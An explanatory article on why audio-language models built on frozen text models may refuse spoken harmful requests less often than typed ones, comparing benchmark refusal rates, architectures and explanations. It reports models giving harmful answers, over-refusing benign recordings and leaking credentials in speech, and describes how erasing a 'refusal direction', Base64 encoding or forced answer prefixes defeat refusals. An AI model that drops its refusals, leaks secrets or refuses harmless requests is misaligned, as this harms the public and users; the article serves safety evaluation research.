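# Why audio-language models built on a frozen language model can fail to refuse spoken harmful requests

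## What is an audio-language model with a frozen language model?

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts recorded sound as well as text and answers in words. Developers build most of these models by taking a text chat model that already follows typed instructions and refuses harmful ones, attaching components that process sound, and training the combination until it answers spoken input sensibly. The original text model is called the backbone. Some developers leave all of its weights unchanged during this training, and the backbone is then called frozen.

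In many voice assistants, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only that transcript, so a spoken request arrives as ordinary text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls these cascaded systems. In an audio-language model with a frozen backbone, the backbone instead receives vectors computed from the sound, with no intermediate transcript.

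### From sound to answer

Suppose someone takes four seconds to ask aloud, "How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?" *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (Kubo, Sun and Tang, 2026) describes the typical path such a recording takes through the model. It goes first to an audio encoder, then to a thin network that fits the encoder's output to the language model, or backbone, and then to the backbone. Papers call the thin network an adapter, a connector or a projector.

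Freeze-Omni, a speech dialogue model from Tencent, gives an idea of the sizes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Freeze-Omni*, cut the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measure the energy in each frequency band. Four seconds of speech make about 400 such frames. The encoder, with roughly 350 million parameters, shortens the sequence by a factor of four and runs it through 24 transformer layers. The projector halves it again. Fifty vectors are left, one for every 80 milliseconds of sound. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, write the whole path as

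$$h = P_\theta(E(x)),$$

where $x$ is the recording, $E$ the encoder, $P_\theta$ the projector with its trainable weights $\theta$, and $h$ the resulting sequence. Each vector in $h$ is a projected audio embedding.

A tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has one row in the embedding table, a list of vectors that the model learned in training. The small model in Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) has 200,064 tokens, with 3,072 numbers in each row. Any typed request can only be a sequence of these rows. A projected audio embedding also has 3,072 numbers, but they can take any values, so the embedding may not be close to any row in the table. Some designers prevent this. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), each moment of speech becomes a weighted average of 16 rows of the table. An ordinary projector has to learn where to put its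 vectors. According to *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026), a projector for a frozen model must match the width of the text embeddings, compress the sequence to the length that text would have, and align the vectors with text in meaning. Freeze-Omni uses fifty vectors for a sentence of about a dozen tokens, which suggests that not every design compresses speech that far.

Before a question reaches the backbone, a chat template surrounds it with marker tokens that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's. According to Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox*, the prompt contains a placeholder token, which the software replaces with the audio embeddings. The backbone therefore receives a mixed sequence, with text embeddings from the template at both ends and projected audio embeddings in between.

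The backbone is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Phi-4-Mini. At each position in the sequence it carries a vector, the hidden state, which starts out as the embedding and changes a little at every layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the change at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

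The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, works on one position alone. Information flows only forward, so the hidden states at the closing template tokens, which follow the question, can draw on all of it. The backbone computes the first token of its answer from the last of these states. The formulas are the same wherever the starting vector came from, so the same matrices multiply a row of the embedding table and a vector computed from audio.

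### Three ways of adding audio

When the language model is frozen, training changes only the projector and sometimes the encoder. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) describes a popular recipe, SLAM, that trains only the projector, although the language model often holds more than 90% of all parameters. Meta also left its language model unchanged during speech training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

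Other developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As *On decoder-only architecture for speech-to-text and large language model integration* (2023) explains, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed while training adjusts two much thinner matrices, whose product the model adds to $W$. Phi-4-Multimodal, the version of Phi-4-Mini that takes images and audio, has audio additions of rank 320 on all its attention and MLP layers. A square matrix 3,072 wide would then have about 2 million trained parameters alongside 9.4 million fixed ones. Microsoft still describes the base model as "entirely frozen", and *AuRA* (2026) uses similar language for a model with LoRA in its early layers. The stored matrices don't change, but speech passes through $W$ plus the addition, which is a different function from $W$, so the backbone is not frozen in the strict sense. If such a model answers a spoken request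 that it refuses in writing, the additions are an obvious possible cause.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey, says that training the whole system is optimal but takes a lot of computation. The parts being trained can also change from stage to stage. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that trains only the audio encoder and freezes the language model, which had already gained multimodal abilities in earlier stages. Readers therefore need the full training history to tell whether a frozen language model is still the original text model.

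### Why developers freeze the backbone

The usual reason for freezing the language model is to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data. Wang and colleagues give this reason for Freeze-Omni. Matching the amount of text used to train a language model would take on the order of a million hours of spoken question-and-answer data, which few researchers can collect, and they argue that fine-tuning on anything less inevitably harms the model's original "intelligence". Freezing also let them train Freeze-Omni on only 8 GPUs, with 60,000 multi-round conversations in addition to 110,000 hours of transcribed speech.

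The language model's abilities do not always carry over fully to speech. Freeze-Omni's backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scores 45.13% on typed Web Questions, and Freeze-Omni scores 44.73% when the same questions are spoken. On Trivia QA, the scores are 63.93% typed and 53.88% spoken. Wang and colleagues describe this as the same level of intelligence in both modalities, which fits the Web Questions results but overstates the Trivia QA results.

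Language models do lose text ability when they are trained on speech, but the amount varies widely. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 48,000 hours of transcribed English. Its average over eight text benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.5% with full fine-tuning and to 33.4% with LoRA. That was a harsh test, with unusually large LoRA matrices and no text in the training mix. Kubo and colleagues used a more ordinary LoRA on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 57.8 to 2.0. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) reports a far smaller loss for a fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, from 58.7% to 55.7% on typed Web Questions. Developers can also counter forgetting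 by mixing earlier text data back in, which *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls experience replay. A frozen backbone doesn't need this, because its answers to typed text cannot change. Zhou and colleagues add that when a better text model comes out, developers can train a new projector for it without repeating the expensive later stages.

Freezing the language model reduces accuracy, mostly on sounds other than speech. Kubo and colleagues compared a frozen backbone behind a simple projector with the same backbone fine-tuned using LoRA. Word error rates on clean read speech were almost equal, at 2.33% for the frozen version and 2.26% for the LoRA version. On questions about everyday sounds, the frozen version got 62.6% wrong and the LoRA version 45.4%. They conclude that input embeddings alone give limited control over a frozen model.

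### How the backbone learned to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers then train it to refuse harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on typed requests paired with example answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. This raises the probability of the refusal's words after that kind of request. In preference training, developers use a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and train the model to make the better one relatively more likely.

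Outsiders can observe this process in OLMo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from each training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often its 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version. Preference training raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% after the last stage, reinforcement learning. In this family, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The training method can also affect how a model computes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three models by different methods and found that the method changed how each model computed it, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from one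 backbone to another.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes audio models' refusals as inherited from safety training on text and not reinforced with audio safety data. It also found that harmless audio fine-tuning can suppress these refusals through LoRA updates in the late layers. A strictly frozen backbone receives no such updates, so it avoids this particular damage.

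### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the place where a chat model's hidden states register that a refusal is due. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless typed instructions through a model, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

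They did this at every layer $l$ and at every template position $i$ after the instruction, then used a small validation set to pick the single vector $r$ with the strongest effect on refusal, called the refusal direction. To test whether it causes refusals, they erased it from the hidden states, replacing each state $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Across 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused. Adding $r$ to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. Erasing $r$ through an equivalent edit to the weights raised the share of harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B, and from 0.0% to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt.

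*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. Papers also define a refusal direction differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused, whereas Arditi and colleagues compare harmful requests with harmless ones. The template tokens after a request are text even when the request is spoken, so researchers can compute a direction from typed prompts and look for it at the same positions after a spoken one.

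### Comparing typed and spoken requests

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, whether the requests are plain or use elaborate tricks. To detect refusals, Arditi and colleagues search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses GPT-4 to label each response as refusing or following, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compares the probabilities of typical refusal words at the start of the answer. Harmfulness must be judged separately, and Arditi and colleagues use another classifier for this.

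Some reports treat the refusal rate and the attack success rate as one measure. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, defines refusal accuracy as the inverse of the attack success rate. This is risky with speech, because a model that mishears a request may neither refuse it nor give harmful help. If a model mishears "lock" as "clock" and explains how to open a clock, the refusal rate falls but the attack success rate doesn't change.

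The cleanest comparison gives one model each request both typed and spoken. The text-speech refusal gap is the typed refusal rate minus the spoken one. If a model declined 95 of 100 typed requests and 70 of the same 100 spoken, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Aloufi and colleagues built material for such comparisons from 14 categories of unsafe prompt with 100 samples each, all in one synthetic voice with a neutral tone so that accent and emotion could not affect the result. They found systematic differences between audio and text, but one of their two models was Phi-4-Multimodal, where the cause could be either the sound or the weights altered by its LoRA additions.

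Freezing the backbone rules out that second possibility. The model refuses typed requests at the same rate as the original chat model. The spoken request about the neighbour's lock passes through the same weights as the typed one, and only the vectors in the middle of the sequence differ. When the model refuses the typed request but answers the spoken one, the weights that produced the refusal are still intact.

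## How often do these models refuse spoken harmful requests?

Published refusal rates for spoken harmful requests range from 11% to nearly 100%, even among models that share a text backbone. Three groups of researchers have measured these rates using plain requests.

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested voice assistants on 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of short requests for harmful help. The requests average 12 words, or just under five seconds of speech. GPT-4o rewrote symbols and other text that is hard to pronounce, and Google's text-to-speech system then converted the requests to speech. Models that accept typed input also received every request as text. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

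*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 246 requests from four collections, with near-duplicates removed, spoken by the same Google system. It mainly tests jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a refusal, but it includes the plain requests as a baseline. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as harmful. These figures are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

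*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) is mainly about which layers refusals depend on. Foo and Lee first measured how often each model refused plain spoken requests, but they don't report refusal rates for typed requests for comparison.

The table combines the three sets of results. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a missing measurement. Chen and colleagues measured the paired typed and spoken AdvBench rates, and the spoken rates without a typed counterpart come from later runs of the same test. The second column gives what the three papers state about training. The papers usually name a model's base but don't say which of its weights changed.

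| Model | Language model's weights during audio training | AdvBench refused, typed | AdvBench refused, spoken | Peng and colleagues: harmful answers, typed | Peng and colleagues: harmful answers, spoken | Foo and Lee: refused, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser plus Llama 3.1 8B | unchanged; receives only a transcript | 96.54 | 98.08 | – | – | – |
| Freeze-Omni | frozen | – | 97.30 | 9.8 | 13.0 | – |
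| DeSTA2.5 | frozen; also receives a transcript | – | – | – | – | 87 |
| DiVA | not stated | 99.23 | 98.27 | 5.3 | 7.7 | – |
| Ultravox v0.4.1, 8B | not stated | – | 98.46 | – | – | 83 |
| Qwen2-Audio | not stated | 96.73 | 96.73 | 6.9 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | not stated | – | – | – | – | 100 |
| VITA-1.5 | not stated | – | 97.69 | 12.6 | 14.6 | – |
| VITA-1.0 | not stated | 95.19 | 26.73 | 12.6 | 41.5 | – |
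| Mini-Omni2 | not stated | 92.88 | 57.50 | – | – | – |
| Mini-Omni | not stated | 86.35 | 37.12 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-Omni | changed | 98.46 | 11.35 | 9.6 | 58.9 | almost none |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | not stated | – | – | – | – | 68 |
| Voxtral | not stated | – | – | – | – | 60 |

### A few models with very large gaps

LLaMA-Omni has the largest gap between its refusal rates for typed and spoken requests, at 87 percentage points. It refused 512 of the 520 requests when they were typed and only 59 when they were spoken. The gap is 68 points for VITA-1.0, 49 for Mini-Omni and 35 for Mini-Omni2. DiVA refused 516 typed requests and 511 spoken ones, and Qwen2-Audio refused 503 of each.

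The language model in the first row's pipeline receives only text, yet it refused eight more requests when a speech recogniser had transcribed them than when it received the original wording. Small changes in wording can evidently shift the count by that much, so DiVA's loss of five refusals is not evidence of a problem with speech.

Across the twelve models that Peng and colleagues tested, the average share of harmful answers rises from 17.0% for typed requests to 21.5% for spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for all of this increase. Among the other ten models, the average falls from 18.2% to 15.8%, mostly because SpeechGPT and Spirit LM cope poorly with spoken input and so give harmful help less often. Among the remaining eight, the average rises from 12.1% to 13.7%.

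Peng and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that models which feed continuous audio features to the language model suffer a "fatal" mismatch between speech and text unless developers correct it, and that models which turn sound into discrete tokens are safer. Of the seven open models they tested that use continuous features, five have a gap of less than four points between speech and text. One of these, SALMONN, answers so many typed requests harmfully (38.2%) that it refuses few to begin with. The other four show that a language model can take in projected audio embeddings and refuse about as often as it does with text.

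A large gap can also disappear between versions of a model. VITA-1.0 refused 26.73% of the spoken AdvBench requests, and VITA-1.5 refused 97.69%. By then the developers had replaced the Mixtral base with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, so the improvement can't be credited to better handling of sound alone.

### LLaMA-Omni's language model was not frozen

LLaMA-Omni is not a clear example of a frozen text model that refuses typed harmful requests but not spoken ones, because its typed scores show that the text model has changed. LLaMA-Omni and the pipeline in the table both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a test of formatting instructions, the pipeline's language model followed every instruction in 73.91% of typed prompts, compared with 45.38% for LLaMA-Omni. Averaged over all the typed tests, the pipeline scored 81.43 and LLaMA-Omni scored 74.26. A frozen backbone would have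 kept the original scores, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to additional tuning.

After that tuning, LLaMA-Omni refused slightly more typed requests than the pipeline did, even though its other abilities on typed input had declined. The refusal rates don't show whether the spoken refusals disappeared because the language model's weights changed, because of the way the projector delivers speech, or because of both together.

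Ultravox v0.4.1, which also uses Llama 3.1 8B, refused 98.46% of the same spoken requests. A language model of this family can therefore refuse nearly all of AdvBench when it receives the requests as audio embeddings, so LLaMA-Omni's result must come from how its developers built or trained it.

### Models whose language model is known to be frozen

Freeze-Omni is the best test case in the table because its backbone is frozen and gets no transcript. It refused 97.30% of the spoken AdvBench requests. Peng and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 24 of 246 typed requests (9.8%) and 32 of 246 spoken ones (13.0%).

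Freeze-Omni takes text only through its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. To test the typed requests in that comparison, Peng and colleagues therefore added each one to the end of the system prompt and supplied one second of silence as the audio. A chat model may treat a harmful request differently when it appears in the system prompt, so the 9.8% isn't necessarily the rate for an ordinary typed message, and the gap due to speech could be somewhat larger or smaller than three points.

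DeSTA2.5 also has a frozen language model, and it refused 87% of the spoken requests that Foo and Lee used. Its language model receives a text transcript from a speech recogniser alongside the audio embeddings, so its refusals could depend on the transcript alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about frozen models that have to rely on projected audio embeddings.

The papers behind the table do not state whether DiVA's or Ultravox's language model stayed frozen. If Ultravox's did, its spoken refusal rate can be roughly compared with that of the pipeline's Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 96.54% of the typed requests. Ultravox v0.4.1 would then have lost no refusals overall. Other versions of Ultravox refused between 91.20% and 99.23% of the spoken requests. The lowest rate belongs to a version built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The test has no typed rate for that model, so it is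 unclear whether speech had anything to do with the roughly 9% of requests it did not refuse.

Ultravox also shows how much a refusal rate depends on the test. Version 0.4.1 refused 98.46% of the AdvBench requests but only 83% of those used by Foo and Lee, although 498 of the 588 harmful prompts in their full set also come from AdvBench. Their refusal rates seem to come from a smaller run, since they mention 41 prompts that Audio Flamingo 3 refused, which at its 68% refusal rate implies about 60 prompts in total. Ultravox would then have failed to refuse about ten, too many for chance to explain if its true refusal rate were 98%. The choice of prompts, the different synthetic voice and the scoring method could each have contributed. Foo and Lee scored answers with a classifier, while Chen and colleagues searched for stock phrases.

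The evidence that strictly frozen models lose many refusals in speech is therefore weak. Freeze-Omni is the only model in these tests that has a language model known to be frozen, uses no transcript, and has both typed and spoken results. It gave eight more harmful answers out of 246 when requests were spoken. None of the models with a large gap is known to have a frozen language model, and the one with the largest gap does not have one. But one model's result doesn't show that freezing protects refusals in general. VITA-1.0 and the two Mini-Omni models would be important counterexamples if their language models had stayed frozen, but Chen and colleagues give only their base models and audio encoders.

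### Where the expectation of failure came from

An earlier study, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), did much to create the impression that speaking a harmful request keeps a model from refusing it. The study tested four open audio-language models and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 350 questions about prohibited topics from the FigStep collection. It put each question to each model five times, with random sampling so that the answers varied, and ran the whole experiment three times. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, judged the answers.

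The paper's main result is an average attack success rate of 69.14% for spoken questions on the open models, where an attack succeeds if any of the five answers to a question is harmful. On average, 51.4% of individual answers were harmful. Two of the four models were versions of SALMONN, whose Vicuna backbones had no safety training. Vicuna-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 68.19% of the plain typed questions, so lost refusals can't explain SALMONN's high rates for speech.

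The results for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio are more informative because Yang and colleagues compared both models with Qwen-7B-Chat, a text model that does refuse. They added a request for detailed steps to both the typed and the spoken questions. Qwen-7B-Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 21.81% of typed questions. Qwen-Audio did so for 44.00% of typed questions and 77.24% of spoken ones, and Qwen2-Audio did so for 28.48% of typed questions and 56.67% of spoken ones.

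Yang and colleagues summarise this as an average safety drop of 45 points between the text backbone and the audio models. About 14 of those points appeared even when the audio models received typed questions. A strictly frozen copy of Qwen-7B-Chat would show no such drop on typed questions, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to multimodal training diluting the backbone's safety. The audio models were therefore almost certainly not frozen copies of the chat model they were compared with. Chen and colleagues also list plain Qwen-7B, not the chat version, as Qwen2-Audio's base. If that is right, the Qwen2-Audio comparison is between two models descended from Qwen-7B, rather than one model before and after it gained audio.

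The other 31 points appeared when the same audio model received the questions as speech instead of text. This text-speech gap needs explaining because Qwen2-Audio has almost none in the table above. One possible reason is the added instruction. In the spoken condition, the model received a typed sentence asking for detailed steps and a separate recording of the harmful question, so the typed part of the prompt was harmless and encouraged an answer. Chen and colleagues played the spoken request without any such sentence. The questions, the sampling and the judge also differed, so the instruction is only a plausible cause.

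Results for newer models suggest the opposite. For *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prepared 8,708 plainly harmful items in English and Chinese, each as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. They threw out any recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. They tested eight models or variants, including Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio, GPT-4o-Audio and two versions of Gemini 3.

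All the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests, and moving from text to speech did not substantially lower their refusal rates. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed English requests, the lowest rate of any model, but 92.1% of the clean recordings. Under jailbreak attacks, typed requests also produced more harmful output than spoken ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models write longer and more detailed harmful answers to text and give short refusals to audio.

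Other safeguards carried over to speech less well. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 23.9% of credentials, such as account numbers and API keys, when users asked it in text to repeat, format or save them, and 77.7% when they asked in clean speech. A model that refuses harmful requests equally well in text and speech can still protect secrets much less well in speech.

VoxSafeBench shows that a model can accept speech without a large refusal gap. It is less informative about frozen backbones, because it includes none of the models in the table above that are known to be frozen. Wang and colleagues chose models for their strong understanding of audio. Developers who adjust the whole model for audio can directly teach it to refuse harmful spoken requests, but with a frozen language model they can teach refusal only through the components in front of it.

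### What the refusal rates leave out

Searching for stock phrases is easy and repeatable, but it checks only how an answer is worded, not how the model interpreted the request. It can count "Sorry, I didn't catch that" as safe if "Sorry" is on the list, and it counts a refusal in unusual words as unsafe. Speech makes the first error more likely because a model may apologise when it can't make out a recording.

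Grading for harm has the opposite weakness, because an irrelevant answer counts as safe. LLaMA-Omni failed to refuse 88.65% of the spoken AdvBench requests, but only 58.9% of its answers to the spoken requests in the tests by Peng and colleagues were harmful. For VITA-1.0 the figures are 73.27% and 41.5%. The two tests used different requests, so their figures can't be subtracted, but they are consistent with many answers being neither refusals nor useful to someone with bad intentions. For example, Peng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 and SALMONN often replied with "Sure" or a promise to help, and then gave nothing of substance. Their judge was reliable by its own criteria, since human reviewers disagreed with only three of the 180 verdicts they checked.

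AdvBench is also easy. All but one of the models that took it in typed form refused more than 92% of the requests, and several refused 98% or 99%. Many of the requests are near copies of one another, and Peng and colleagues used a version that an earlier team had cut from 520 prompts to 50. A model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe will probably refuse the next ten, so the 520 requests are not 520 separate tests. Blunt requests may also hide a small effect of speech. If speech slightly weakened a model's tendency to refuse, the model would first stop refusing borderline requests, and AdvBench has few of these. The more varied requests in JALMBench should make such an effect easier to detect, and there the gaps for DiVA and Freeze-Omni were two and three points.

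Nearly all of the speech in these tests is synthetic, and Foo and Lee used only synthetic voices. For plain requests, human and synthetic voices seem to give similar results. Peng and colleagues asked six PhD students to record some of their requests. The harmful-answer rate was 12.8% with human voices and 13.0% with the standard synthetic voice for Freeze-Omni, 7.5% and 7.7% for DiVA, and 57.5% and 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni. Accent had a larger effect on Freeze-Omni, whose rate rose to 18.3% with synthetic Indian English. However, the students were reading from a script, while people talking to an assistant at home hesitate, restart and speak over other noise.

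A final problem with refusal rates is that a model can score 100% by refusing everything. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) measured how often audio models refuse requests they should answer. They wrote sentences that sound harmful alone and mixed them with background sound that makes them benign, such as the noise of a kitchen, a sports match or a video game. Human reviewers judged 92.0% of a sample harmful without the background sound and 95.3% benign with it. The twelve models tested refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the benign recordings.

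The same study combines both kinds of error in one score. With $T$ as the share of harmful recordings that a model refuses and $O$ as the share of benign recordings that it refuses, the score is

$$\text{MB} = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}.$$

The published scores are 82.80% for Qwen2-Audio and 47.97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Solving the formula for $T$ gives about 83% for both, so a table of refusal rates for harmful speech would make the two models look equally good. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly refused nearly four times as many of the benign recordings. Some of those mistakes may be due more to poor listening than to caution, since a model has to notice the background sound and connect it with the words before it can tell that the request is harmless.

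Yang and colleagues did not test Freeze-Omni, DiVA, Ultravox or DeSTA2.5. Foo and Lee provide a partial check on Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, which both met their minimum standard of refusing at least 70% of harmful prompts and answering at least 80% of benign ones. Freeze-Omni and DiVA scored 4.03 and 3.67 out of 5 for their answers to ordinary spoken questions, so they do not refuse everything. But those questions were far from borderline, so the scores do not measure how often either model refuses a harmless request that sounds alarming.

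## How could refusals be lost when no weight of the language model has changed?

Freeze-Omni refuses spoken requests almost as often as typed ones, but its frozen backbone does not guarantee this. Freezing preserves a chat model's refusals of typed requests exactly. The guarantee is much weaker for speech, where refusals could be lost in at least three ways.

### What freezing guarantees

Write $f$ for the backbone, $E$ for its embedding table, $A$ for the audio encoder and $P$ for the projector. (Zhou and colleagues use $E$ for the encoder instead.) Leaving out the chat template, which is the same in both cases, the model answers a typed request $t$ and a recording $s$ by computing

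$$f(E(t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(P(A(s))).$$

Audio training changes $P$ and sometimes $A$, but not $f$ or $E$, so the first expression keeps the same value for every possible $t$. Refusals can weaken substantially when developers do change the language model. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), the average attack success rate against LLaMA-2 Chat 7B rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after training to accept images, and the model also refused fewer typed harmful requests.

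The guarantee covers only sequences made entirely of text. If someone asks a question aloud and then types a follow-up, the backbone also attends to the audio vectors from the first turn, so its answer to the typed message may differ from the original model's. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that accept images, cites an earlier finding that adding a blank picture to a harmful typed request can make a model produce harmful content that it otherwise would not.

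Safety training took place before the projector existed and used only rows of $E$ as input, so the backbone was never trained to refuse requests that reach it as speech through $A$ and $P$. Refusals would carry over exactly if $P(A(s)) = E(t)$, where $t$ is the transcript of $s$, because $f$ would then receive the same input. Most designs can't meet this condition. Freeze-Omni, for instance, produces several times more vectors than the transcript has tokens, so the two sequences can't be equal.

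DiVA comes closer. The benchmark papers don't say whether its backbone was frozen, but *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that the weights of Llama 3 stayed unchanged throughout training. This makes DiVA a second frozen model, alongside Freeze-Omni, with hardly any gap. Its projector produces a fixed number of vectors, more than the transcript has tokens, and part of the training pulls the last vectors towards the transcript's embeddings. Even if those matched perfectly, the earlier vectors would have no counterpart in the text.

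Bringing the audio embeddings close to the text embeddings may not be enough either. Held and colleagues warn that small differences in input embeddings can change a model's behaviour considerably. When they trained only on the distance between audio and text embeddings, the model performed poorly even though the distance became small. Because $f$ is continuous, a small enough change in its input cannot turn a clear refusal into an answer, but continuity alone doesn't determine how small the change must be.

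Refusals can also carry over when the inputs differ, provided the backbone ends up in the same state. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the last hidden state $h$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(O h),$$

where $O$, the output matrix, is frozen too. Held and colleagues use this to show that if a recording and its transcript lead to the same $h$, they also lead to the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the typed request makes an apology likely, so does the spoken one. This only covers the first token. To choose the second, the backbone attends to the audio positions again, and their hidden states may still differ from those for text.

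*AudioChatLlama* (Fathullah, Wu and colleagues, 2023) kept Llama-2-chat completely frozen and trained the audio encoder so that a recording would produce the response Llama had given to its transcript. The paper measured the match by perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty. On audiobook recordings, the perplexity of Llama's earlier response was 1.383 after the typed transcript and 1.544 after the recording, which means the typical probability of each token fell from about 72% to 65%. The recording did slightly better than a transcript in which a speech recogniser had got 7.5% of the words wrong (1.575). The match is close, but these figures are averages over ordinary sentences and could hide a large change in the few answers that should be refusals.

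### Mismatched generalization

The usual explanation for refusals lost in speech is that projected audio embeddings are out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs on which the backbone learned to refuse. The idea comes from research on text jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were still vulnerable to some jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by ordering it to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The second is mismatched generalization, where the model gains abilities in areas where it was not trained to refuse, because pretraining uses much more varied text than safety training.

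Wei and colleagues' clearest example uses Base64, which encodes text as characters that most people can't read. Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was written in Base64. They think that large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, while safety training probably includes no requests written in it. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that unusual tokenization of ordinary typed text also weakens refusals, and they link this to safety data that contain only clean text.

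Speech only partly fits Wei and colleagues' definition of mismatched generalization, which is failure on inputs that are outside the safety training data but within the scope of pretraining. Projected audio embeddings are outside both, because a text model receives no audio vectors in pretraining and could not interpret the output of an untrained projector. The model can follow speech only after developers train the projector until the frozen backbone gives sensible answers. The mismatch arises because developers deliberately train the model to understand speech but often leave refusal to carry over by itself. This makes the out-of-distribution explanation hard to separate from one based on the projector's training.

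Some researchers present the explanation as established. According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), adding images moves a model's internal representations away from those of the text its backbone was optimised for, and the safety training does not transfer to the new region. For audio, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that inherited refusals are "fragile to the distributional shift introduced by audio encoder representations". But they fine-tuned the backbone and froze the encoder, the reverse of a frozen-backbone model. Before fine-tuning, their three models gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of spoken AdvBench requests, so the shift alone had not caused many failures to refuse.

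### A weak and a strong version

"Out of distribution" can mean two things here. In the weak sense, it means that the audio vectors are not in the embedding table. This is true of almost any vector, because the table is a finite list and an ordinary projector can output any values. Common descriptions of the architecture can obscure this. *SARSteer* (2025), for example, describes audio as "projected into the textual embedding space", but such a projection guarantees only that the vectors have the right number of coordinates.

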